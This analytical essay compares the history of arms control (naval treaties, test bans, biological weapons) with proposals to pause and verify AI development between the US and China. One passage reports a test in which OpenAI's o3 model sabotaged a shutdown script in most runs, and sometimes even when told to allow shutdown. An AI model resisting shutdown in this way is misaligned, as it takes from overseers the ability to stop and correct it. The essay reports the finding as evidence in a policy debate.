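Coe and Vaynman use Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War as an example. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not examine its weapons work without learning how it protected him. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took his obstruction as proof that he had weapons to hide.

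The same trade-off helps explain why the interwar powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Spies could count battleships, but checking aircraft factories or army stores would have required inspectors. British ministers feared that inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany. In a 1932 memorandum quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the Admiralty expected to notice any large excess in a ship's tonnage without inspection. Yet its experts later largely believed Germany's false figure for the Bismarck. States may therefore agree to limits without inspections because they overestimate their ability to detect violations.

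The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to fit into this theory, because governments signed it even though their intelligence services could not verify compliance. Coe and Vaynman count an agreement as a deal only if the parties refrain from arming, and by that definition the Soviet Union never made one. This definition makes the case consistent with the theory, but the theory then explains only who complies, not why so many governments sign.

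Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, as summarised by Daley in *Proving the Negative* (2026), holds that instruments determine the range of uncertainty and politicians decide how much of it to accept. Opponents of a treaty can use any remaining doubt to demand more inspection. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have this power only because inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them would reveal too much. The 1963 dispute over whether to have three inspections or seven fits Gallagher's account better, since neither number offered much assurance.

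### Weapons that look like civilian goods

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe grade technologies on two scales to determine which ones make the trade-off severe. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, judging by the technology's size and appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If a technology is widely used, an inspector who comes to look at one use will see many others.

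| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements without inspectors, or with restricted access: warships, aircraft, tanks |
| Hard to distinguish | Agreements with intrusive inspection: nuclear material, chemical weapons | A "dead zone": biology after 1953, spacecraft after 1970, cyber weapons |

Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart because the same equipment can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. States have still let inspectors in, since inspecting an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's army. When West German officials discussed such inspections in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage and did not mention wider military risks.

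Spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to tell apart by purpose. In the 1960s American analysts could identify what most Soviet satellites were for. By the late 1970s a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. Inspections might have shown what each craft was for, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much about other American systems. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

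The two theories differ on why the superpowers could not freeze their missile forces in 1964 but could limit them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles had changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from the same sites. By the end of the decade the missiles were in underground silos, and American intelligence could tell them from space launchers, largely for reasons other than better cameras. Better satellites and the changes to the missiles probably both helped.

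Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 episodes involving 24 technologies. They graded the episodes themselves and judged that 23 strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. Their standard was sometimes generous. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as moderate support partly because it lacks verification and is therefore flawed, though they had expected severe problems to prevent any agreement.

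The theory fits the worst breach in the table, which occurred in an industry where a weapons plant could pass for a drug factory. It is less useful for warships such as the Mogami-class cruisers, which were plainly military. The deception there lay in passing off one kind of warship as another, or a heavy ship as a light one, and the distinction between military and civilian uses does not cover this.

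### What states are willing to give up

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) surveyed attempts to control weapons from the ancient world to the present and divided the causes of success into desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness, by which they mean needless suffering, harm to civilians or a threat to the political order. Feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether armed forces can keep to it, whether others can check compliance, and how many countries have to agree.

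Whether restraint holds depends most on the weapon's military value. Lamberth and Scharre note that states have banned poison gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, and conclude that control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Clarity also matters, because a total ban leaves less room for argument than a rule about when a weapon is allowed. The ability to comply matters too. Britain and Germany began the Second World War by avoiding each other's cities, until German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin in reply.

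That example concerns the use of weapons in war, where a mistake can bring retaliation within days, while the table covers building and testing in peacetime, when governments have more time to find out what happened.

Battleships fit the military-value explanation awkwardly, because the powers were racing to build them in 1921 and yet limited them first. Scharre and Lamberth's definition allows for this, since a state weighs its wish to keep a weapon against its wish to deny it to others. Japan disliked having fewer battleships than America but feared an unlimited American programme more. Biological weapons raise a different problem, because Nixon thought he could do without them while Moscow built a huge programme around them. A weapon's value to one party is therefore a poor guide to whether the other will keep its promise.

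### Readiness, balance, deadlines and retaliation

In the table's cases, keeping the ability to respond affected how much a restrained country lost more than it affected whether its rival cheated. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the United States could quickly resume its own tests underground, where it had kept sites ready, but not in the atmosphere. Britain let its armour industry shrink and could not quickly rebuild it. The exception is biological weapons. The United States kept no arsenal of them but still lost little because it had nuclear weapons.

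Rivals of unequal strength have accepted limits. The naval powers kept unequal ratios for fourteen years, and in the 1990s the wide American lead in nuclear testing even helped restraint last. Inequality did more to undermine restraint on the weaker side. Japan came to resent its ratio and left the naval treaties, and the Soviet Union, which was behind in testing, ended the moratorium of 1958–1961. Some analysts still hold that only states of roughly equal strength will accept limits. Vaynman and Volpe think this may be right about China, which seems unwilling to discuss arms control until it catches up with the United States.

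The theory that a fixed term encourages cheating near its end fits Japan's early design work on the Yamato but explains the other cases poorly. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, and the Soviet Union breached it from the start. The Soviet Union also broke its open-ended pledge during the 1958–1961 nuclear test moratorium, whereas the United States and Britain kept their fixed-term ones. Biologists also observed a pause they knew would be short.

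Retaliation has the best statistical support as an explanation for why restraint held or failed. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other nearly always did too. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". The pattern is weaker in peacetime. The Western powers hardly punished Moscow for its biological weapons programme, and Britain rewarded Germany's submarine building with a new treaty, so a government could have learned that breaches would bring little punishment. But when France and China went on testing in the 1990s, the United States, Britain and Russia did not retaliate, and the wider halt survived.

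Part of the difficulty is that people use the same explanation for whether a party breaks its promise and how much it gains by doing so. Whether it breaks the promise depends mainly on secrecy and how much it wants the weapon. Its gain depends more on what its rival still has, such as a long lead, another weapon that does the same job, or factories that can restart production.

### Gray's paradox

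The strategist Colin Gray thought that none of these details could rescue arms control between enemies. In his view, a government that wants to overturn the existing order needs weapons to do it, so it will refuse limits that matter or break them once they get in its way. Governments with compatible aims can agree on limits but have little need for them. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, points out that the United States neither wants nor needs an arms control treaty with Britain or France. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) applies Gray's view to a century of American experience.

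Dodge adds that democracies make matters worse for themselves. She argues that Washington overlooks violations to protect negotiations, and observes even the "spirit" of an agreement after its rivals have stopped observing the text. Both works come from the National Institute for Public Policy, which is sceptical of arms control, but the complaint has some basis, since Western governments were slow to confront Moscow over its biological weapons programme.

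Coe and Vaynman's model counters Gray directly. A state that can detect cheating in time and respond need not trust its rival or care whether that rival wants to overturn the existing order. Hostile states should then be able to make a deal whenever they can find a safe way to check it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences report *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* argues that several treaties with Moscow stabilized the competition and made it more predictable.

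Another answer is that rivals can agree without sharing aims. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John D. Maurer distinguishes three reasons for negotiating: to disarm, to make war less likely, and to gain an advantage. Governments usually pursue more than one of these aims at a time, as the Nixon administration did over missile defences. Even if Moscow wanted an advantage from a treaty, that does not prove the treaty failed, because Washington may have wanted one too.

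Vaynman has since argued that political upheaval inside a country can make its enemies more willing to reach agreements with it. Her 2026 book, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, counts leadership changes and social unrest among the causes. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* is closer to Gray, arguing that an agreement's design matters only once both sides are seriously open to having one.

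The naval treaties fit Gray's argument best, since they broke down after relations in East Asia had. The Limited Test Ban Treaty is the hardest case for him, because Washington and Moscow signed it the year after the Cuban missile crisis and did not test in the atmosphere for the rest of the Cold War. A defender of Gray could answer that the treaty left the arms race intact, which is fair, because both sides tested more than before. A defender could also answer that tension had eased by the summer of 1963. That reply is risky for his theory, because if any agreement that works is taken as proof that the parties were no longer real enemies, no case could ever count against it.

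Dodge also claims that no adversary reciprocated American restraint after the Cold War. The United States had itself failed to reciprocate Soviet restraint in 1985, when it continued nuclear testing after Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests.

### Three cases outside the main set

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which the United States left in 2002, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences and relied on each side's own intelligence to check compliance. The best-known compliance dispute was over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. A treaty without inspectors can cover a large, fixed radar because satellites can observe its construction. Trachtenberg's main complaint is about offensive missiles, which the ABM Treaty did not limit. American officials had hoped that Moscow would need fewer missiles if it had no defences to overcome, but the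 largest build-up of Soviet missiles able to strike American forces came after the signing. He and Dodge regard this as exploitation. But Dodge also argues that adversaries arm for their own reasons, largely regardless of what America does. If so, the Soviet Union would have built many of those missiles anyway, and American restraint can't be blamed for all of them.

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Washington first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The final agreement gave narrower access, including a sensor at one factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the inspections were to end after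 a set period, leaving each side to rely on its own intelligence. Yet the negotiators had wanted inspectors because these missiles were small and mobile, and satellites could lose track of them. Trachtenberg says President Trump withdrew from the treaty in his first term because Moscow had violated it. The two countries had eliminated a whole class of missiles under inspection, but the treaty later collapsed over a new one. This history supports the emphasis on checking, but it also counts against treating a treaty's early compliance as a guide to its later years.

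In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow withdrew nuclear weapons through matching unilateral announcements. These gave neither side a right to inspect the other, so anyone who thinks restraint depends on verification should have expected little from them. The withdrawals are also an exception to Dodge's claim that nobody reciprocated American reductions. They fit Gray's view better, because the Cold War was ending and the weapons had lost much of their purpose. The matching announcements show that both governments were willing to hold back, though they do not prove that each did everything it announced.

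### Which cases people remember

People who argue about pauses tend to cite dramatic examples, such as the Soviet biological weapons programme. Few cite the bans on blinding lasers or on nuclear weapons on the seabed, which Lamberth and Scharre list among the early prohibitions that have worked. This selection makes restraint look more dangerous than it is.

The choice of what to limit has the opposite effect. If states mostly sign limits on weapons they can spare, or on activities they expect they can check, a good record of compliance is weak evidence of what would happen if they signed limits on the rest. To reduce this problem, Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their list. States had little reason to limit these components, so the lack of agreements would have made the theory look stronger than it was.

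We can't know how much cheating has gone undetected. Defectors did much to expose both the Soviet and Iraqi biological programmes, and one of them, Saddam's son-in-law, left because of a family quarrel. If a hidden programme has a one-in-ten chance of exposure each year, about a third will still be secret after ten years. But it would be a mistake to assume hidden cheating wherever inspectors find nothing. By 2002 American intelligence had concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, although Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996. Analysts knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of evidence did not surprise them.

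## How far the historical cases apply to AI

In July 2026 two American authors used the record of arms control to argue against any agreement to limit AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, begin with China's motives. China is behind in the most capable models and in the chips that run them, they write, so it would gain from rules that slowed everyone else. American law would make American companies obey those rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would see to it that Chinese ones did not. They also think that nobody could verify compliance. The United States should therefore keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from China, and build AI as quickly as possible. (Dodge is the scholar who applied Gray's view to a century of American arms control. Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies.)

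### Versailles, Moscow and the rule of law

Dodge and Hochberg cite Versailles because the Allies knew that Germany was breaking the treaty but lacked the will to stop it. The German submarine programme supports this. But Versailles bound only Germany, so the Allies had no matching limit to drop in response and had to confront Germany to enforce the treaty. If two countries had both stopped training new AI models and one broke the agreement, the other could respond by resuming its own training, which takes much less resolve. It might still hesitate, as the United States did when it learned of the Soviet biological weapons programme and did not restart its own.

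Dodge and Hochberg's second precedent is the Soviet Union's "extremely poor" compliance with arms control treaties, but that compliance varied a great deal from one treaty to another. The biological programme was as bad as they say. Yet Moscow kept to the ban on atmospheric tests, and most of the evidence that it broke the 150-kiloton limit disappeared once the two governments measured each other's explosions. They also argue that a cheater keeps learning about the banned weapons while the honest party stops. This happened with biological weapons after 1972. It would happen to some extent in an AI pause, since nobody can study a model that nobody has trained, although research on existing models could continue.

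The claim that the law would bind only one side is partly right. An American company that broke a treaty would risk prosecution, and an employee who exposed it could go to a newspaper or a court. But American officials decided in secret that their hydronuclear experiments fell outside the moratorium of 1958–1961, so the law did not determine what the promise covered. Dodge and Hochberg also show how badly American rules on AI chips have worked. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over a scheme that allegedly disguised where servers with restricted chips were going, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use such chips through cloud services. If American law can't control American products, that is a reason to want physical checks in both countries.

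The last step in their argument is about the technology itself. The same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign, without any change that an inspector could see. They conclude that AI is an input to the whole economy, like electricity, and that treating it as a class of weapon is a category error. This is a good objection to a treaty about how people use AI. A limit on training would not need to cover those uses, because verifying it would mean counting chips and establishing what large groups of them had been doing for several months.

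Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on similar knowledge. They want controls on cloud access and on chips, including those "already in the wild", and the United States can't enforce these without knowing where the chips are. Enforcing a limit on training is harder, though, because a single violator might win by evading it, while an export ban slows China down even if some chips get through.

A verified freeze would keep China behind, just as the halt in nuclear testing preserves an American lead of about a thousand tests over China. Being behind is therefore also an odd reason for China to want a treaty. China would gain only if it cheated or if the limit slowed the leader more, so the argument that it wants a treaty because it is behind depends almost entirely on whether anyone could catch the cheating.

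### Cases of technologies left alone

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, took the opposite view of history in *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 essay on technological restraint. AI Impacts, a research group, has likewise collected case studies of technologies that people held back from despite a strong incentive, such as nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These collections are a useful correction because fewer historians study weapons that were never built than treaties that were broken.

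Cases in which countries gave up a technology are weaker evidence about how rivals behave. A country that gives up nuclear power pays more for electricity, but no enemy can use that decision to overpower it. In many cases, a single government also made the choice for domestic reasons, so these cases provide little evidence about what happens when one side suspects the other of continuing. Some of the technologies may also have been less attractive than they looked.

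Supporters of an AI treaty more often cite the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* replies that there were five recognised nuclear powers when that treaty was ratified and that four more countries have since acquired the bomb. It credits other countries' restraint more to American protection of allies than to the treaty. Even so, nine is far fewer than the 15 or 20 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 there would be by 1975. A more serious problem for the comparison is that the treaty let the five keep their weapons. Rival great powers only had to stop others from arming, which suited all of them, while an AI treaty would require them to restrict their own AI development. Four exceptions would also be too many if a single uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe.

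The Free Beacon also argues that a pause comes too late, because Chinese hackers have already used a freely available model to attack Taiwanese government websites. A pause on training could keep developers from building more capable models, but it would not take that one out of circulation.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) find a more hopeful precedent in the Cuban missile crisis, a shock that they say led rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty within a year of the crisis. This suggests that political attitudes could change fast, though a government can't plan on a crisis that stops just short of disaster.

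### Where AI differs

Unlike battleships, AI models are sold to the public and earn their makers a great deal of money, so a pause would be costly from the first day and companies would have a reason to fight it. Commercial use also makes violations easier to hide, because chips that answer customers' questions look much like chips that train a new model. On Vaynman and Volpe's two scales, AI seems to belong with biology in the "dead zone", where agreement is hardest. Daley places large training clusters between biology and fixed missiles, because they are physical installations that need power, cooling and a fragile supply chain. A limit could also let companies keep selling their existing models, which would reduce the cost.

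Most leading AI developers are private companies. The governments that signed the naval treaties ordered the ships themselves, but an AI treaty would have to work through laws that companies can lobby against. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists company influence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, though it rates this as reversible. Company employees may also disclose violations, and many signed the open letter of July 2026. But a large workforce does not guarantee exposure. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and it still took a defector to reveal it.

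The supply of chips is the feature of AI that most favours a limit, and none of the historical weapons had a close equivalent. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. A few governments could therefore cut off the supply of new chips. According to *The Closing Window*, new production is much easier to track than chips already sold, but this advantage would end if the industry became more dispersed or chips could be made without today's enormous plants. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that such chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years.

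Large data centres, like warships, are impossible to hide. The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, at a site in Texas larger than Central Park. But British attachés could see the Japanese cruiser Mogami without knowing her weight, and a satellite can find a data centre without showing whether it is training a model. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several smaller sites.

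A violation would be hard to undo because models can be copied. Owners of surplus battleships had to scrap them, and rivals could see the result, but a violator that promised to delete a trained model could keep a copy of the file. Copying also helps followers, though, so they would gain less if the leader paused. Dodge and Hochberg think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained a model on the output of Western ones. If that is typical, an American halt would leave Chinese developers with less to learn from. The Soviet biological programme had depended on American research in a similar way.

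Any fixed limit on training becomes harder to enforce as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the number of chips needed to train a given model halved every year. A run that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 3,000 after five years and about 100 after ten, and a project that small is easy to conceal. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because companies discover many of the improvements by training models, but it would not stop improving.

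A pause also affects the risk of development after it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that stops while the available computing power keeps growing. Each month of pause uses up a month of the laboratory's lead and exposes it to any danger from its current model, but the extra computing power later lets it move faster through more dangerous levels. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the outset adds 0.028 to the paper's measure of accumulated risk during the pause and removes 0.201 afterwards. A pause that begins in month 12.8 leaves the total unchanged, and a later one raises it. The result assumes that moving twice as fast makes each step only twice as dangerous per month. If danger rises more steeply than speed, catching up quickly could itself add risk. The paper also cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that chips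 left idle under an international agreement could cause a very rapid advance when the agreement ended. That would resemble the Soviet breakout of 1961, with chips ready for use instead of bombs.

Two further differences probably matter more than these. In the historical cases, parties that exploited restraint usually gained little, because their rivals kept large forces or could catch up. This would not hold for AI if the first country to build a sufficiently advanced system could keep its lead permanently. Daley thinks that even an agreement between rivals to warn each other of large training runs is plausible only when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last.

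The other difference is that an advanced AI could endanger the country that builds it. A hydrogen bomb had no tendency to act by itself, so the closest precedent is recombinant DNA, where an escaped microbe would have infected the laboratory first. Dodge and Hochberg supply some evidence for this danger. In May 2025 Palisade, a research organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7 of 100. These were contrived tests of a model that is now old. Dodge and Hochberg nevertheless write that AI is developing "a mind of their own", and then recommend building it as fast as possible. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of this part of their article, which they edited.)

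An AI able to secure a permanent lead would also be a serious danger if its makers lost control of it. A government that trusts its own engineers to keep control will think mainly about the lead. Only governments that lack this trust are in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to pause as long as the others do.

### What inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues divide the task of verification in two. Inspectors would have to confirm that each country's declared computing was what it claimed, and that it had no undeclared computing on a large scale, by which they mean thousands of chips used for months. They describe six ways of doing this:

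| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; a country may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | A device that both sides have examined reads the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show whether declared work accounts for all the activity | Needs trusted computers to repeat some of the work |
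| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Hard for third parties to confirm |

Baker and colleagues think any one of these verification methods, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. The last three are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work. Until engineers make substantial progress on the first three, a determined state could probably get around them. Baker and colleagues also admit that inspectors might perfectly verify compliance with a technical rule that doesn't make anyone safer.

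In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could begin at once by visiting known sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Each site would then account for its chip-hours and show that any unexplained hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

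Astra's training used 100,000 chips for five months, or about 360 million chip-hours. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of the work at a site of that size, 18 million chip-hours would remain unexplained over the same period, a twentieth of what such a run needs. Twenty such sites together could hide a whole run. Fithian says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI, which limits what China could hide this way at present.

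Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 might exchange data freely with one another, but the group's outside connection would be too slow for the constant updates that a shared training run requires. The group could still send written answers to customers. Scher and Thiergart expect this restriction to need only minor changes to existing technology, but the great majority of their other methods need years of research. They also worry that a state could scatter a secret run over sites of about 5,000 chips each. They assume throughout that leaders badly want an agreement.

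Aarne and Petrie propose that each AI chip carry a second processor to enforce agreed rules. Two blocs that distrust each other could each make one such processor, and the chip would work only when both gave the same result. Inspectors would test a random one in a thousand of the finished devices. A violator that slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production would have a 63 percent chance of being caught, rising to more than 99 percent with 5,000, provided the testers could recognise a doctored device. Sampling therefore works well against a secret training run, which needs many doctored devices. It would almost certainly miss the theft of a finished model, which might take only one. Countries would also have to register the powerful chips made before the scheme began.

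Daley doubts that better instruments would solve the problem of verification. He considers a US–China rule requiring each country to declare training runs above a certain size, and gives three warnings. First, extending Coe and Vaynman's argument about why arms control is rare, he warns that the records that prove compliance also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work. Second, AI will get better at extracting such secrets, even from narrow reports, so a country has to fear what its rival's future systems could learn from stored data. Third, politicians decide how much doubt about compliance to accept, as they did over the number of inspections in 1963.

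Each problem makes the others worse. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Daley therefore wants systems that reveal only whether a country is complying and let the inspected side check what they reveal. He calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. He also wants experts from both sides to test the methods together before negotiating positions harden, as seismologists did for the nuclear test ban. The seismologists' work took two decades, which he thinks is far too slow for AI.

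### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised in an article in Mint. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. Some of these chips might have an approved model built permanently into their circuits. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones arrived. The pause could last ten years or more. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared, open research at a few internationally governed sites.

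This would gradually make evasion harder by shrinking the supply of suitable hardware. A violator that wanted a model well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to disguise their use. Today's leading companies would keep selling their models, and Eichengreen and colleagues accept that these companies might become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

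The plan is weakest during the transition. Until the old chips are gone, it needs a nearly complete census of them and the same unfinished verification tools as every other proposal. According to the proposal, the possible length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. The proposal covers only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause and each can check the other. It offers the two governments a way to keep an agreement but does not explain how they would come to want one, and Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness was possibly the hardest part.

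### How much a hidden project could gain

Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run after the model is finished and copied provides "information, not a warning". How much that matters depends on how fast AI is improving. According to Anthropic's figures, relayed by Fudan University, the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, and had reached about 12 hours. If a hidden project kept that pace while its rival stood still, its advantage after t months would be

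2^(t/4).

| Months before detection | Gain at the full pace | Gain at half the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 18 | 23 times | 4.8 times |

At the full pace, a project that began with 12-hour tasks would reach tasks of about 34 hours after six months and about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, after eighteen months.

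These figures are an upper bound for most hidden projects. The four-month trend comes from several companies that buy more chips every year, hire openly and learn from one another's releases. A secret project would be limited to the hardware it could conceal, and its paused rivals would publish less for it to use. An AI that can do tasks 23 times as long also does not make a country 23 times as powerful. A violator may also start behind, though an American one would not. Amodei puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so a Chinese project that began a year behind would need twelve months at full pace to draw level.

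The bound could fail if AI sped up the hidden work. *AI breakout time, a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, a LessWrong post, argues that each new model helps to build its successor, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than the fifth before it. On this reasoning, a pause should begin well short of that capability, so that inspectors have more time to find a violator before it gets there. But an earlier limit would also require companies to give up more useful models and inspectors to watch smaller projects.

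Navies had much more time to respond to a violation. The two battleships that Britain began in January 1937 took almost four years to finish. If a rival had learned of such a ship eighteen months into construction, it would have been less than half built, and the rival could have started its own long before the first one sailed. In the same eighteen months, an AI developer could complete at least three training runs as long as Astra's. An inspection system adequate for the Washington Treaty could therefore detect every AI violation but be useless because it detected them too late.

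### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down. They held talks on AI in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After Xi Jinping visited the White House that month, they agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

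On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An incident channel can reduce the risk of a misunderstanding, but it does not limit AI development.

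Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human must take part in any major military decision involving AI. This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The Chinese foreign ministry described the result more cautiously, speaking of keeping AI under human control and mentioning no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

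Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least minimal safety mechanisms would be good. When asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. That is still a change from September, when he was publicly rejecting guardrails.

Competition over chips meanwhile intensified. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would be rented abroad and another 7 percent would come from smuggled chips. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the race for AI supremacy (The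 Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that Beijing said the new rules violated what the two presidents had agreed, but kept its side of the trade truce for the time being.

By reducing the number of chips in China, these restrictions would make a secret Chinese project smaller and slower. But they would also give China more reason to reject a freeze that locked in its disadvantage, much as Japanese officers came to reject a naval limit of 60 percent of American tonnage.

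Many in Washington want a larger lead over China before they would accept slowing down. Amodei similarly warns in his September essay that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She thinks the required lead keeps growing because Americans count Chinese strengths that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. The United States has also kept much of its research talent from China. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

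Qian's evidence suggests the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead, at least while the chip shortage lasts. It is weaker evidence about a long pause, which would give China time to build its own chip industry. Bessent himself thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind.

Washington and Beijing can make some preparations without either committing to a limit. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to work out joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
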